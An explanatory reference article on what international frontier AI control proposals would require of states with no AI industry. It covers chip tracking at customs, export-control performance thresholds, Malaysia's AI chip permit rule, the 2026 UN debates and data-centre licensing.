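# Minimum frontier AI control duties for states with no AI industry

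## Which states are meant, and what might they be asked to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build them with chips made by even fewer companies. Researchers, company heads and the Secretary-General of the United Nations have called for international rules on such models, and some of the proposals would bind every state in the world. Most of those states have no company that builds frontier models and no factory that makes the chips. As of December 2026, no treaty, Security Council decision or other instrument obliges all states to control frontier AI. An account of what such a duty would require of Zambia or Malaysia therefore has to draw on the proposals and on rules that some states already enforce at home.

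A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, so developers use accelerators, which are chips that perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on other chips, in another country, without repeating the training.

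Most proposals for international control start with AI chips, because governments can find and count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on the chips being expensive and specialised, and on frontier development requiring thousands of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but the chips are shipped elsewhere, and a state that builds no AI of its own may have them in a freight warehouse, a university or a foreign company's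 data centre.

### Three kinds of state

A "state with no AI industry" is one that has neither a frontier AI developer nor advanced chip production. It may still trade in AI chips or host data centres that others own or use. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are borderline cases. Malaysia packages and tests chips and Singapore makes older types, but neither fabricates AI processors. The United Arab Emirates has funded its own models, though none at the frontier. However these cases are classified, at most about twenty states have an AI industry, and the United Nations has 193 members.

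The best-known count of AI computing by country comes from the University of Oxford. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between where a data centre is located, which country's company operates it, and which country's company supplied its accelerators. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025, using the Oxford group's data, that 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the sites that other organisations rent for AI work. By that count, about 160 UN members had no specialised AI data centre. The count covers what nine large cloud providers offered their customers at the end of 2024, so it leaves out machines that governments, universities and companies keep for their own use.

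Computing power is even more concentrated than the number of sites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset and China had 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. The dataset, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total. Both sets of figures are more than eighteen months old, and companies have built a lot since, so the share of the countries that host foreign data centres may well have changed.

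States with no AI industry differ greatly in what they would have to control, so it helps to distinguish three kinds. A low-compute state has almost no AI chips, perhaps a few servers at a university, a bank or a telephone company. Zambia, Malawi and Fiji are likely examples. A trading hub, such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, is a state that chips pass through on their way elsewhere. A host state, such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, has large data centres on its territory, often for foreign customers. These categories overlap, since chips also pass through Malaysia, and the Emirates also host large data centres.

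Much of the public evidence about enforcement outside the chip-making countries comes from Malaysia and Singapore, which are unusual. Both have far more chip trade or data-centre capacity than most countries of their size, and their customs services and regulators work well by world standards. If a duty is too much for Singapore's customs service, a poorer trading hub will probably fail at it. But success in Singapore is poor evidence about Malawi, which would have fewer chips to find but also far fewer people to look for them.

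### What the proposals would ask of every state

The most detailed text is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would hold a veto over its technical body. The regime is much harsher than any government has endorsed, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. The draft is useful here because it goes article by article and gives numbers, which they describe as best guesses.

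The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP everywhere. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, with American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is set slightly below the compute already in use by 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A low-compute state would have little to do beyond writing the ban into law, because nobody there trains at such a scale. A third limit, on further training of existing models, could matter more to it. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights, so even an organisation with no frontier ambitions could download one and train it further. The draft therefore forbids anyone to use more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of such a model.

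The article on chips creates most of the administrative work. Any cluster with more computing power or more total memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit, so the rule would apply even to a well-equipped university department. Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate all such clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It would have to keep a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Transferring AI chips, at home or abroad, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's consent. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body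 had arranged a certificate of their destruction.

The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training runs at will but would need years to complete a prohibited one.

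Clusters of that size would probably be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They call 1,000 unclear, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. Intelligence services would find the large sites from their buildings and power draw. For the small ones, the draft relies on domestic authorities, who would legally require owners to report, check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and send the police after smugglers. A low-compute state has only small clusters, so nearly all of its share is work that foreign intelligence cannot do for it. The members of the executive council, at first the United States and China, would fund the technical body, but that clause does not cover the pay of a party's customs officers or inspectors.

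The task would also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. On that trend, the size of cluster worth watching would shrink from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years. They therefore propose restricting research on better methods as well, and the chip limit would last only as long as those restrictions held.

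A gentler, staged version would begin with measures for transparency and confidence between states and build up to the full treaty. The commentary on the chip article also considers starting with the largest sites, covering all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 in the following thirty, and then progressively smaller ones. For most states with no AI industry, the early steps would amount to declaring that they have nothing of that size. The acknowledged drawback is that a slower schedule gives a dishonest government more time to hide its chips.

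Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A compliant state would regulate frontier AI at home and keep track of its advanced chips. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate.

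He sets out four phases. In the first, each advanced chip would get a unique identifier and a registry entry. Suppliers would then keep chain-of-custody records, tested by random audits, that make the last recorded holder answerable for a missing chip. In the third phase, manufacturers would build in hardware features such as location verification. Access to chips would depend on taking part in the agency only in the last phase. The registry could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), so governments that neither make nor buy chips in bulk would have to do almost nothing in the early phases.

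The burden would fall mainly on host states. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that lack an effective frontier AI regime and could resent limits on their supply. He also admits that critics could attack the agreement, as they attack the NPT, for dividing the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. His answer to free-riding is that no exporter would want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI work by leaving it unregulated. The threat of losing supply would matter only to a government that wants many chips. A low-compute state would lose little by staying outside the agreement, and a trader there could still receive and re-export small consignments.

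*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual firms or AI projects, for compliance with international oversight standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to export AI chips to it. The import ban would put pressure on more countries than a chip embargo would, because a state that buys no AI chips may still export software or manufactured goods designed with AI. Certification would also demand more of these countries, because it requires a regulator whose work assessors can examine. A low-compute state would have to create one to supervise an industry it does not have.

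### The debate at the United Nations in 2026

Governments have discussed parts of this agenda without agreeing on any of it. The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei called for common testing standards and incident reporting. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, took opposite sides at the Council that month. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the US representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China asked for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

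António Guterres, the Secretary-General, came closer to describing duties. In a Security Council debate on 24 November, he asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted states to use two bodies the General Assembly set up in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both exist for assessment and discussion and cannot bind anyone. Even so, the United States strongly objected when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

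The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and in which every member state has a vote, then took up a Russian draft resolution on the two bodies. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Some Russian reports put the abstentions at 42, including 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters. The plenary Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, and it contains nothing about chips, data centres or customers. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

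The vote is weak evidence of how states would receive a duty to control AI. EconoTimes reports that Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and that the European Union complained of an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its substantive talks had begun. The reasons developing countries gave are more informative. Cuba wanted them to have a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. A government that cannot count on funds for a conference is unlikely to pay for a chip inspectorate by itself. CNews reports that the Russian sponsors stressed wider access to the technology and opposed its monopolisation by a few companies and states. Export controls restrict that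 access, and both Scher and colleagues and Belfield try to reconcile the controls with wider access by offering chips to countries that accept the rules.

### How a duty could become binding

A Security Council decision would be the quickest way to place a duty on every state, because the UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions without each having to ratify them. The model is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004. It obliges every state to refuse support to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against them, and to maintain controls over related materials, including at borders and on exports. States report to a committee of the Council, which cannot itself impose penalties, and implementation has been uneven. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto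 from a permanent member. Given the position of the United States, a permanent member, in September 2026, such a resolution could not pass for now.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so those with the most to gain from staying out can do so. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. The details that matter to inspectors can also take many years to settle. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. But a treaty is the only route that could let a state with no AI industry bargain over the text beforehand, for instance by making its duties depend on equipment and training from richer parties. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly all other states, with sanctions against reluctant ones where necessary. Their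 argument depends on the two powers agreeing, and the exchanges at the Council give little sign of that.

Standards can also spread from a club. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, although they are not a treaty. Assessors from other countries visit each jurisdiction and rate its technical compliance (whether the required laws and powers exist) and its effectiveness (whether they produce results). Countries have generally scored better on technical compliance than on effectiveness. The FATF can publicly list a jurisdiction with serious failings, and banks elsewhere then treat business with it as riskier. Trager and colleagues take the FATF as one of their models. An AI club would need an equivalent of the banks, meaning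 companies whose caution would hurt an uncertified country. Chip suppliers and large cloud providers are the obvious candidates.

Finally, chip-exporting states can attach conditions to their sales without other states' approval. The United States has done so since October 2022, when it began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it extended the requirement to more countries a year later. Belfield calls the 2022 controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. This route suits a US government that rejects global governance but wants to protect its lead, and it is the only one of the four already in use. A host state that wants the next generation of accelerators has strong reasons to license its data centres as the exporter asks, and a trading hub may cooperate to keep its distributors supplied. A low-compute state that orders almost no chips has no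 such reason. States can also avoid the conditions if another producer sells comparable chips without them. A duty that binds every state would therefore need one of the other routes, but exporters' conditions could take effect much sooner in the places that hold most of the chips outside the leading countries.

### The minimum package

The duties below are this reference's own combination, which no government or organisation has proposed as a single package. They include the tracking of chips and data centres from the plans of Scher and colleagues and of Belfield, the incident reporting that Amodei requested, and checks on cloud customers, the subject of a US rule of November 2026. They leave out the MIRI draft's restrictions on research and its requirement to gather all but the smallest clusters into declared facilities. The size at which a data centre needs a licence is not fixed here,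 because the cost of the package depends heavily on whether the threshold is 16 chips or 10,000.

- **Chip identification at customs:** recognise AI chips in shipments and record who sends and who receives them.
- **Data-centre licensing:** license sites above a set size, keep a register of their accelerators and inspect them.
- **Cloud customer checks:** make providers establish who rents their computing power and who ultimately owns that customer.
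- **Incident reporting:** make operators report serious AI incidents to a national office that passes the reports abroad.
- **Model controls:** require protection for valuable model weights on the state's territory, and halt a prohibited training run on notice.

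## How would customs officers recognise a controlled AI chip?

Under the first duty in the package, customs officers would have to pick AI chips out of the ordinary trade in electronics. They open few parcels and work mainly from declarations, which give every product a tariff code. Nearly all countries take the first six digits of that code from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification maintained by the World Customs Organization (WCO). Each country can then add its own digits for duties, statistics or permits (Thomson Reuters, *Understanding the Harmonized System and the upcoming HS 2028 changes*), so only the first six are comparable between countries.

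### AI hardware in the tariff

AI chip hardware falls under several six-digit customs codes, each of which also covers ordinary electronics. The clearest evidence is in the rulings that US Customs and Border Protection issues to importers who are unsure how to classify a product.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized AI server with 72 graphics processors in 18 trays. A single rack far exceeds the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a US customs ruling from March 2026, placed both the rack and its separate trays in subheading 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers. Four months later, *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) gave the motherboard of a small desktop PC the code 8471.50.0150, which is also the rack's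 full ten-digit code in the US tariff. Customs officers therefore cannot tell from that code alone whether a shipment contains an AI rack or a part for a home computer.

Subheading 8473.30, for parts and accessories of computers, covers an equally mixed range of goods. The agency applied it in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) to a box with an RTX 5090 graphics card, which people attach to a laptop to play games or run AI programs. It also applied it in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) to an accelerator chassis from the American company SambaNova. SambaNova imported the chassis without its two processors and its memory, and the agency treated it as a part because it could not work without them. In cases like this, an importer can ship the processors separately in a much smaller parcel.

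Even specialists can disagree about a tariff code for years. In 2021 Atlas Power imported Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining boards, each with a GA100 graphics processor, under 8473.30. Customs accepted the code, but the US government later argued in court for 8543.90, a subheading for parts of other electrical machines. Judge Lisa Wang (2026) decided for 8473.30 in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, more than four years after the boards arrived. The boards' ten-digit code is the same one Customs gave an ordinary PC motherboard in *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021).

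European practice differs from American practice even in the first six digits of the tariff code, which are supposed to be shared. Under the US tariff notes that Wang applied, graphics modules fall under 8473.30, whereas the European Commission's *Classifying computers and software* puts graphics cards in 8471.80. The British tax authority, HMRC, also used 8471.80 for a plug-in video card in *Information for ruling 600013700* (2025). A card may therefore leave the United States under one code and enter Europe under another even if both declarations are honest, which would create a gap between the two sides' trade statistics.

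Bare chips, not yet mounted on a board, probably belong in 8542.31, which covers integrated circuits that are processors. The commercial tariff site Wove puts Nvidia's A100 there in *NVIDIA A100 Tensor Core GPU* and suggests 8471.80 for a complete card, but its classifications have no official standing. The manufacturers' classifications are more useful. Anyone can enter up to 25 part numbers in Nvidia's online table and find the HS code and US export control number for each, though Nvidia offers the table "as is" and leaves users responsible for the classification. Intel publishes the same information for its products.

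### Performance decides what is controlled

US export controls use a numbering system of their own. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers, boards and components that contain them. Both depend on how fast the chip is, which the tariff code does not record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that administers the controls, wrote the present form of the test in October 2023. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) adopted a parallel scheme with the codes 3U090 and 4U090, and MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets out the whole calculation. The score is the total processing performance:

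TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Anyone with the data sheet can calculate the TPP by multiplying that speed by the number of bits in the inputs. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), which is above the main threshold of 4,800. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (989 × 16).

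Other chips can have different scores at different bit lengths. Intel's *Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator White Paper* (2024) gives a speed of 1,800 trillion operations a second at both 8 and 16 bits, so the chip scores 14,400 at 8 bits and 28,800 at 16. The higher score counts. Data sheets may also list a second, larger speed for sparse matrices, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the directive requires the figure for dense matrices. An officer who used the sparse figure for an H100 would double its score. That would not change whether the H100 is controlled, but the same mistake could change the result for a chip near the threshold.

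Slower chips may still be controlled if they have high performance for their size. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Malaysia's thresholds are as follows.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3U090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3U090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
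| 3U090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3U090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls into the stricter category if its die is 300 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.7, but is not controlled if its die is 700 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The officer cannot measure the die without taking the chip apart, so the manufacturer has to supply the die area for chips of this class.

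Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are controlled only if their total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. Some gaming hardware reaches that level. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023), Nvidia expected to need licences for its RTX 4090, a gaming card sold in computer shops. A customs service that enforced the thresholds literally would have to check retail parcels as well as data-centre equipment.

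The thresholds also change. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised 3A090.a in January 2025. A year later, BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of refusal for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, while a Gaudi 3, with a TPP of 28,800, would not. A state that copied the American numbers into its own law would have to keep up with these amendments. Companies found even the original 2022 rules hard to follow, and one told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand them. BIS (2023) disagreed but simplified the text.

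### One shipment, step by step

Suppose four servers, each with eight H100s, arrive by air in a low-compute state. A local freight company receives them and intends to send them on to a neighbouring country. The state has copied Malaysia's rule, but nobody in its customs service knows AI hardware.

The freight company's agent files an electronic declaration with a tariff code, a description, a value, a weight and the names of the sender and receiver. A dishonest agent might declare servers as "computer parts" under 8473.30 instead of "servers" under 8471.50. The general US duty is zero under both codes. In any country where that is also true, the false entry loses the treasury no money, so a customs service that exists mainly to collect revenue has little reason to question it.

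Software then compares the declaration with a set of risk rules and selects some consignments for a check. Stopping everything under the two codes would hold up the trade in ordinary computers, so the rules have to combine the code with other signs. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* lists several for companies to watch for: large orders from new or unknown firms, shell companies as buyers, goods bound for a free zone with no clear onward destination, and more chips than a data centre has an evident use for. Price is another sign, although a smuggler can understate it. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs intercepted 30 AI servers in October 2026 and valued them at about $12.2 million, or $400,000 each, although the papers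 described them as electric components.

If the software flags the four servers, an officer asks the agent for the model number and the data sheet. The H100 is well known, and the officer could find its control number in Nvidia's table within minutes. For an unfamiliar chip from a manufacturer without such a table, the officer would have to calculate the TPP and perhaps find the die area. A service without a specialist would probably send the data sheet to the manufacturer or to the exporting country's authorities and hold the goods until somebody replied.

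The officer next looks for a permit and compares its quantity, receiver and destination with the declaration. In Malaysia, a permit applicant must attach the re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification. These papers are useful to a poor state because foreign specialists have already classified the chip. But they can be forged, and an officer without a contact at BIS cannot tell whether an American licence is genuine.

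To inspect a shipment, customs officers have to open the crates. The label on a server usually identifies the server and its manufacturer, but the accelerators are inside, under heat sinks, so someone has to lift the cover or switch the machine on to confirm their number and type. The officer could photograph the labels and send the photos to Nvidia, which should know to whom it sold those units.

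If everything matches, the officer releases the servers. Otherwise the officer needs legal grounds to keep them. Customs laws generally punish false descriptions, which may be easier to prove than a breach of export controls. If the agent described the servers truthfully and only the permit is missing, the state can act only if its law makes shipping without a permit an offence. Apart from the calculation for an unfamiliar chip, every step in this example is ordinary customs work. It is harder to secure a reliable contact abroad who answers before storage charges and complaints force the officer to release the goods.

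### Better codes, lists and serial numbers

A government can add digits to its own tariff codes without consulting anyone. It could split 8471.50 into servers with accelerators and servers without, and set its customs software to require a permit number for the former. Longer codes help only if they list controlled goods separately and importers declare them honestly. The GB300 rack and the PC motherboard, for example, share a ten-digit code. The customs service at the other end of the route would also not recognise the extra digits.

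A new six-digit subheading would apply in all countries that use the HS, but it would take years. The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028 and has 428 new subheadings. The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* describes changes for products such as vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, but mentions none for AI hardware. The WCO's *The Review Cycle of the Harmonized System* scheduled the amendments for adoption in March 2025 and Council approval in June 2025. Governments then have two and a half years to translate the text, change their laws and databases, and train officers. The following edition is due in 2033, according to International Trade Today's *WCO Extends Review Cycle for HS* (2023). On the same timetable, governments would have to agree on a subheading for AI chips by about the middle of 2030.

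The plastic-waste codes are an encouraging precedent, because the WCO redrew them to match the categories of the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste. A treaty on AI chips could lead to new codes in the same way. But a speed threshold agreed in 2030 would probably be out of date before it took effect, given how often BIS has amended its own. Defining the subheading by type, to cover accelerators of any speed and machines that contain them, would make more sense. That would produce usable trade statistics and narrow customs officers' search, and the permit rules could specify which accelerators need approval.

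A published list of model numbers would help much sooner. Chip companies already know which of their products are controlled. TrendForce (2025) reported that Nvidia had named the A100, H100, H200, B200, GB200, L4 and L40S, among others, in a filing with the US stock-market regulator. If an international body or BIS collected such lists and updated them every month, an officer could look up a name without needing the formula or the die area. The list would fail for custom boards, for new models in their first weeks, and for chips with false labels. It would also require manufacturers outside the United States to cooperate.

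Serial numbers would let two customs services compare their records of the same goods. If the exporting country recorded the numbers of 32 H100s and the importing country recorded only 24 of them, both would know that eight were missing and who had held them last. Belfield's proposed registry depends on such records. Malaysia's permit applications include the model, quantity, receiver and route but not yet serial numbers, so a dealer could obtain a permit for one set of servers and reuse it for another of the same model. Typing in 32 numbers takes a few minutes, so the main expense would be a database that several countries can search and trust.

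### Malaysia's permit rule

A permit requirement does not depend on the tariff code. Malaysia, which hosts large data centres but has no frontier AI developer, has required permits for AI chips since 2025. Press reports disagree about the date. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, dated the measure to July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The trade ministry's announcement, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), and the directive are both dated 14 July 2025, and the measure took effect at once. The later date may come from Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), submitted on 17 July 2026.

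The rule covers exports, transit (goods crossing the country on the way to another) and transhipment (goods that move from one ship or aircraft to another). A company first compares its product with the technical parameters. If the product meets them, or if the company cannot tell, it emails an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The secretariat then tells the company whether it needs a permit. Firms with an approved compliance programme can apply for several shipments at once. Because companies also send the form in doubtful cases, the secretariat has a month to make the difficult technical judgement, and officers at the airport don't have to make it.

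The legal basis for Malaysia's permit requirement is weaker than the trade ministry's announcement suggests. The ministry, MITI, declared that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin required a permit, but it acted under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all provision for goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim pointed out in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, exporters must give notice only if they know or suspect such a use, and that the text covers chips from any country, not just the US. MITI's guideline asks for the form whenever a chip meets the parameters, so officials evidently want the broader reading, but a defendant could still argue for the narrower one.

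This matters for any state that would copy the rule, because someone who ships accelerators to a company for a prohibited training run may have no connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. To control frontier AI, the state would need a separate legal basis or would have to add chips to its regular list of strategic goods, a step that MITI was reviewing when it announced the rule. The older laws are still a convenient start, since states passed many of them to carry out Resolution 1540, which Malaysia cited in its notification to the WTO.

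An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.4 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, or up to 10 million if it acted unknowingly. The 30 servers intercepted in October 2026 were worth about 50 million ringgit, so losing a valuable cargo may hurt a smuggler more than the fine.

In its notification, the government entered "00" where other trade measures have a tariff code, so customs software cannot enforce the permit just by blocking one tariff line. Officers have to find shipments whose owners have not applied for a permit and have good reason to describe the goods vaguely. In June 2026, officers inspecting cargo at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 AI servers declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur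 airport*. The seizure is evidence that a capable customs service can catch large consignments under such a rule, but nobody has published how many got through.

### Goods that customs does not examine

Both sets of Malaysian servers were in the airport's free trade zone. Such zones let companies store, repack and re-export goods without paying import duty, and customs officers often ask for less information there than at the border. Goods that change aircraft without leaving the airport may appear only in the airline's cargo list, with a few words of description and no importer responsible for them. Malaysia closed this gap in law by applying its permit rule to free zones and to transit. A trading hub that controlled only imports and ordinary exports would miss the route that these smugglers chose. However, extending the checks would delay cargo, mostly legitimate electronics, and hubs compete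 for cargo on speed.

Malaysia's rule does not require a permit to import accelerators for use in the country, so the authorities learn little from it about those chips, although a planned law would require data centres to disclose how many they import. A register based on customs records would omit every chip that arrived before the rule. Customs officers also have nothing to inspect when a foreign company rents accelerators that are already installed, because its data and programs arrive over the internet.

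## What would licensing data centres involve?

Customs officers lose track of a chip once it leaves the port or airport. Licensing data centres would let the government follow it to the building where it runs. A data centre houses servers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Some companies build data centres for their own use. Others offer colocation, which means they rent space and power to tenants who own the machines. The law would have to cover tenants as well as operators, because an operator may never have seen inside a tenant's servers.

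### Registration and licensing

A state could begin with a register. Every operator above a certain size would have to file the site's address, its owners and tenants, and the number and model of its accelerators, and report any changes. To run the register, a ministry needs a form, a database and staff to follow up late filings. Licensing uses the same information, but operators also need the regulator's permission to run a large site. Officials then have to assess applicants, inspect sites and be willing to punish a company that may be among the country's largest investors.

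| Part of the duty | Registration | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Operators above it file a form | Operators above it need permission |
| Owners and tenants | Names on file | Regulator can refuse an owner or tenant |
| Chip counts | Operator's own figures | Figures that inspectors check |
| Changes | Report afterwards | Approval before large additions or removals |
| Inspection | Rare, to correct the register | Routine, as a condition of the licence |
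| Breaches | Fine for a late or false form | Fine, suspension or loss of the licence |

The law would have to specify how to count chips. With a limit of 16 per building, a company could put 12 H100s in each of ten buildings without needing a licence. Counting by owner would prevent this, unless the company split the chips among ten subsidiaries. Larger sites raise the same problem, because developers can train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several holdings of, say, 5,000 chips could be used together for a large training run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

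Suspension is the strongest power a regulator could have and probably the hardest to use, because hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on the same building as the tenant who broke the rules. Speaking about disruptions in general, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said that many digital services often rely on one data centre, so a failure there affects all of them at once (The Straits Times, *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*). A regulator who can only close the whole site will hesitate to do it. The law would work better if officials could also order the operator to cut power to one tenant's machines, or forbid new chips at the site until the operator has answered their questions.

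### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia already screens new data centres. The government introduced a Data Centre Framework in July 2025, to take effect that October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025). A task force under the trade and digital ministers examines projects. Lowyat.NET's *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that the task force had approved 27 by July 2026, one of which was running. The companies must meet a 30% local content requirement and send compliance reports to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) every six months. Malaysia could extend this reporting to chips.

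On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law to regulate data centres. Operators would have to report their electricity use and how many graphics processors they import, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). The government also wanted to know each site's location, its operator and which hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) are behind it. Johari said that 55 of 117 approved projects had begun operating and that oversight would continue after approval. His total presumably includes projects that did not go through the task force. He explained that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them.

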